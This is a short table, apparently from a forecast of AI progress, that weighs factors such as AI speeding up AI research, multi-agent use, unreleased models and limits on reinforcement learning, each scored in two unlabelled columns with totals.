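| AI speeds up AI research | Up | +6 | +6 |
| Leading users already run many agents at once | Up | +4 | 0 |
| Companies have stronger unreleased models | Up | +2 | +1 |
| Companies release models more often | Up | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning can't keep growing as fast | Down | −3 | −2 |
| Companies delay training or release | Down | −4 | −2 |
| Review and judgement limit the gains | Down | −6 | −2 |
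| Little manual coding is left to replace | Down | −7 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **−8** | **+1** |
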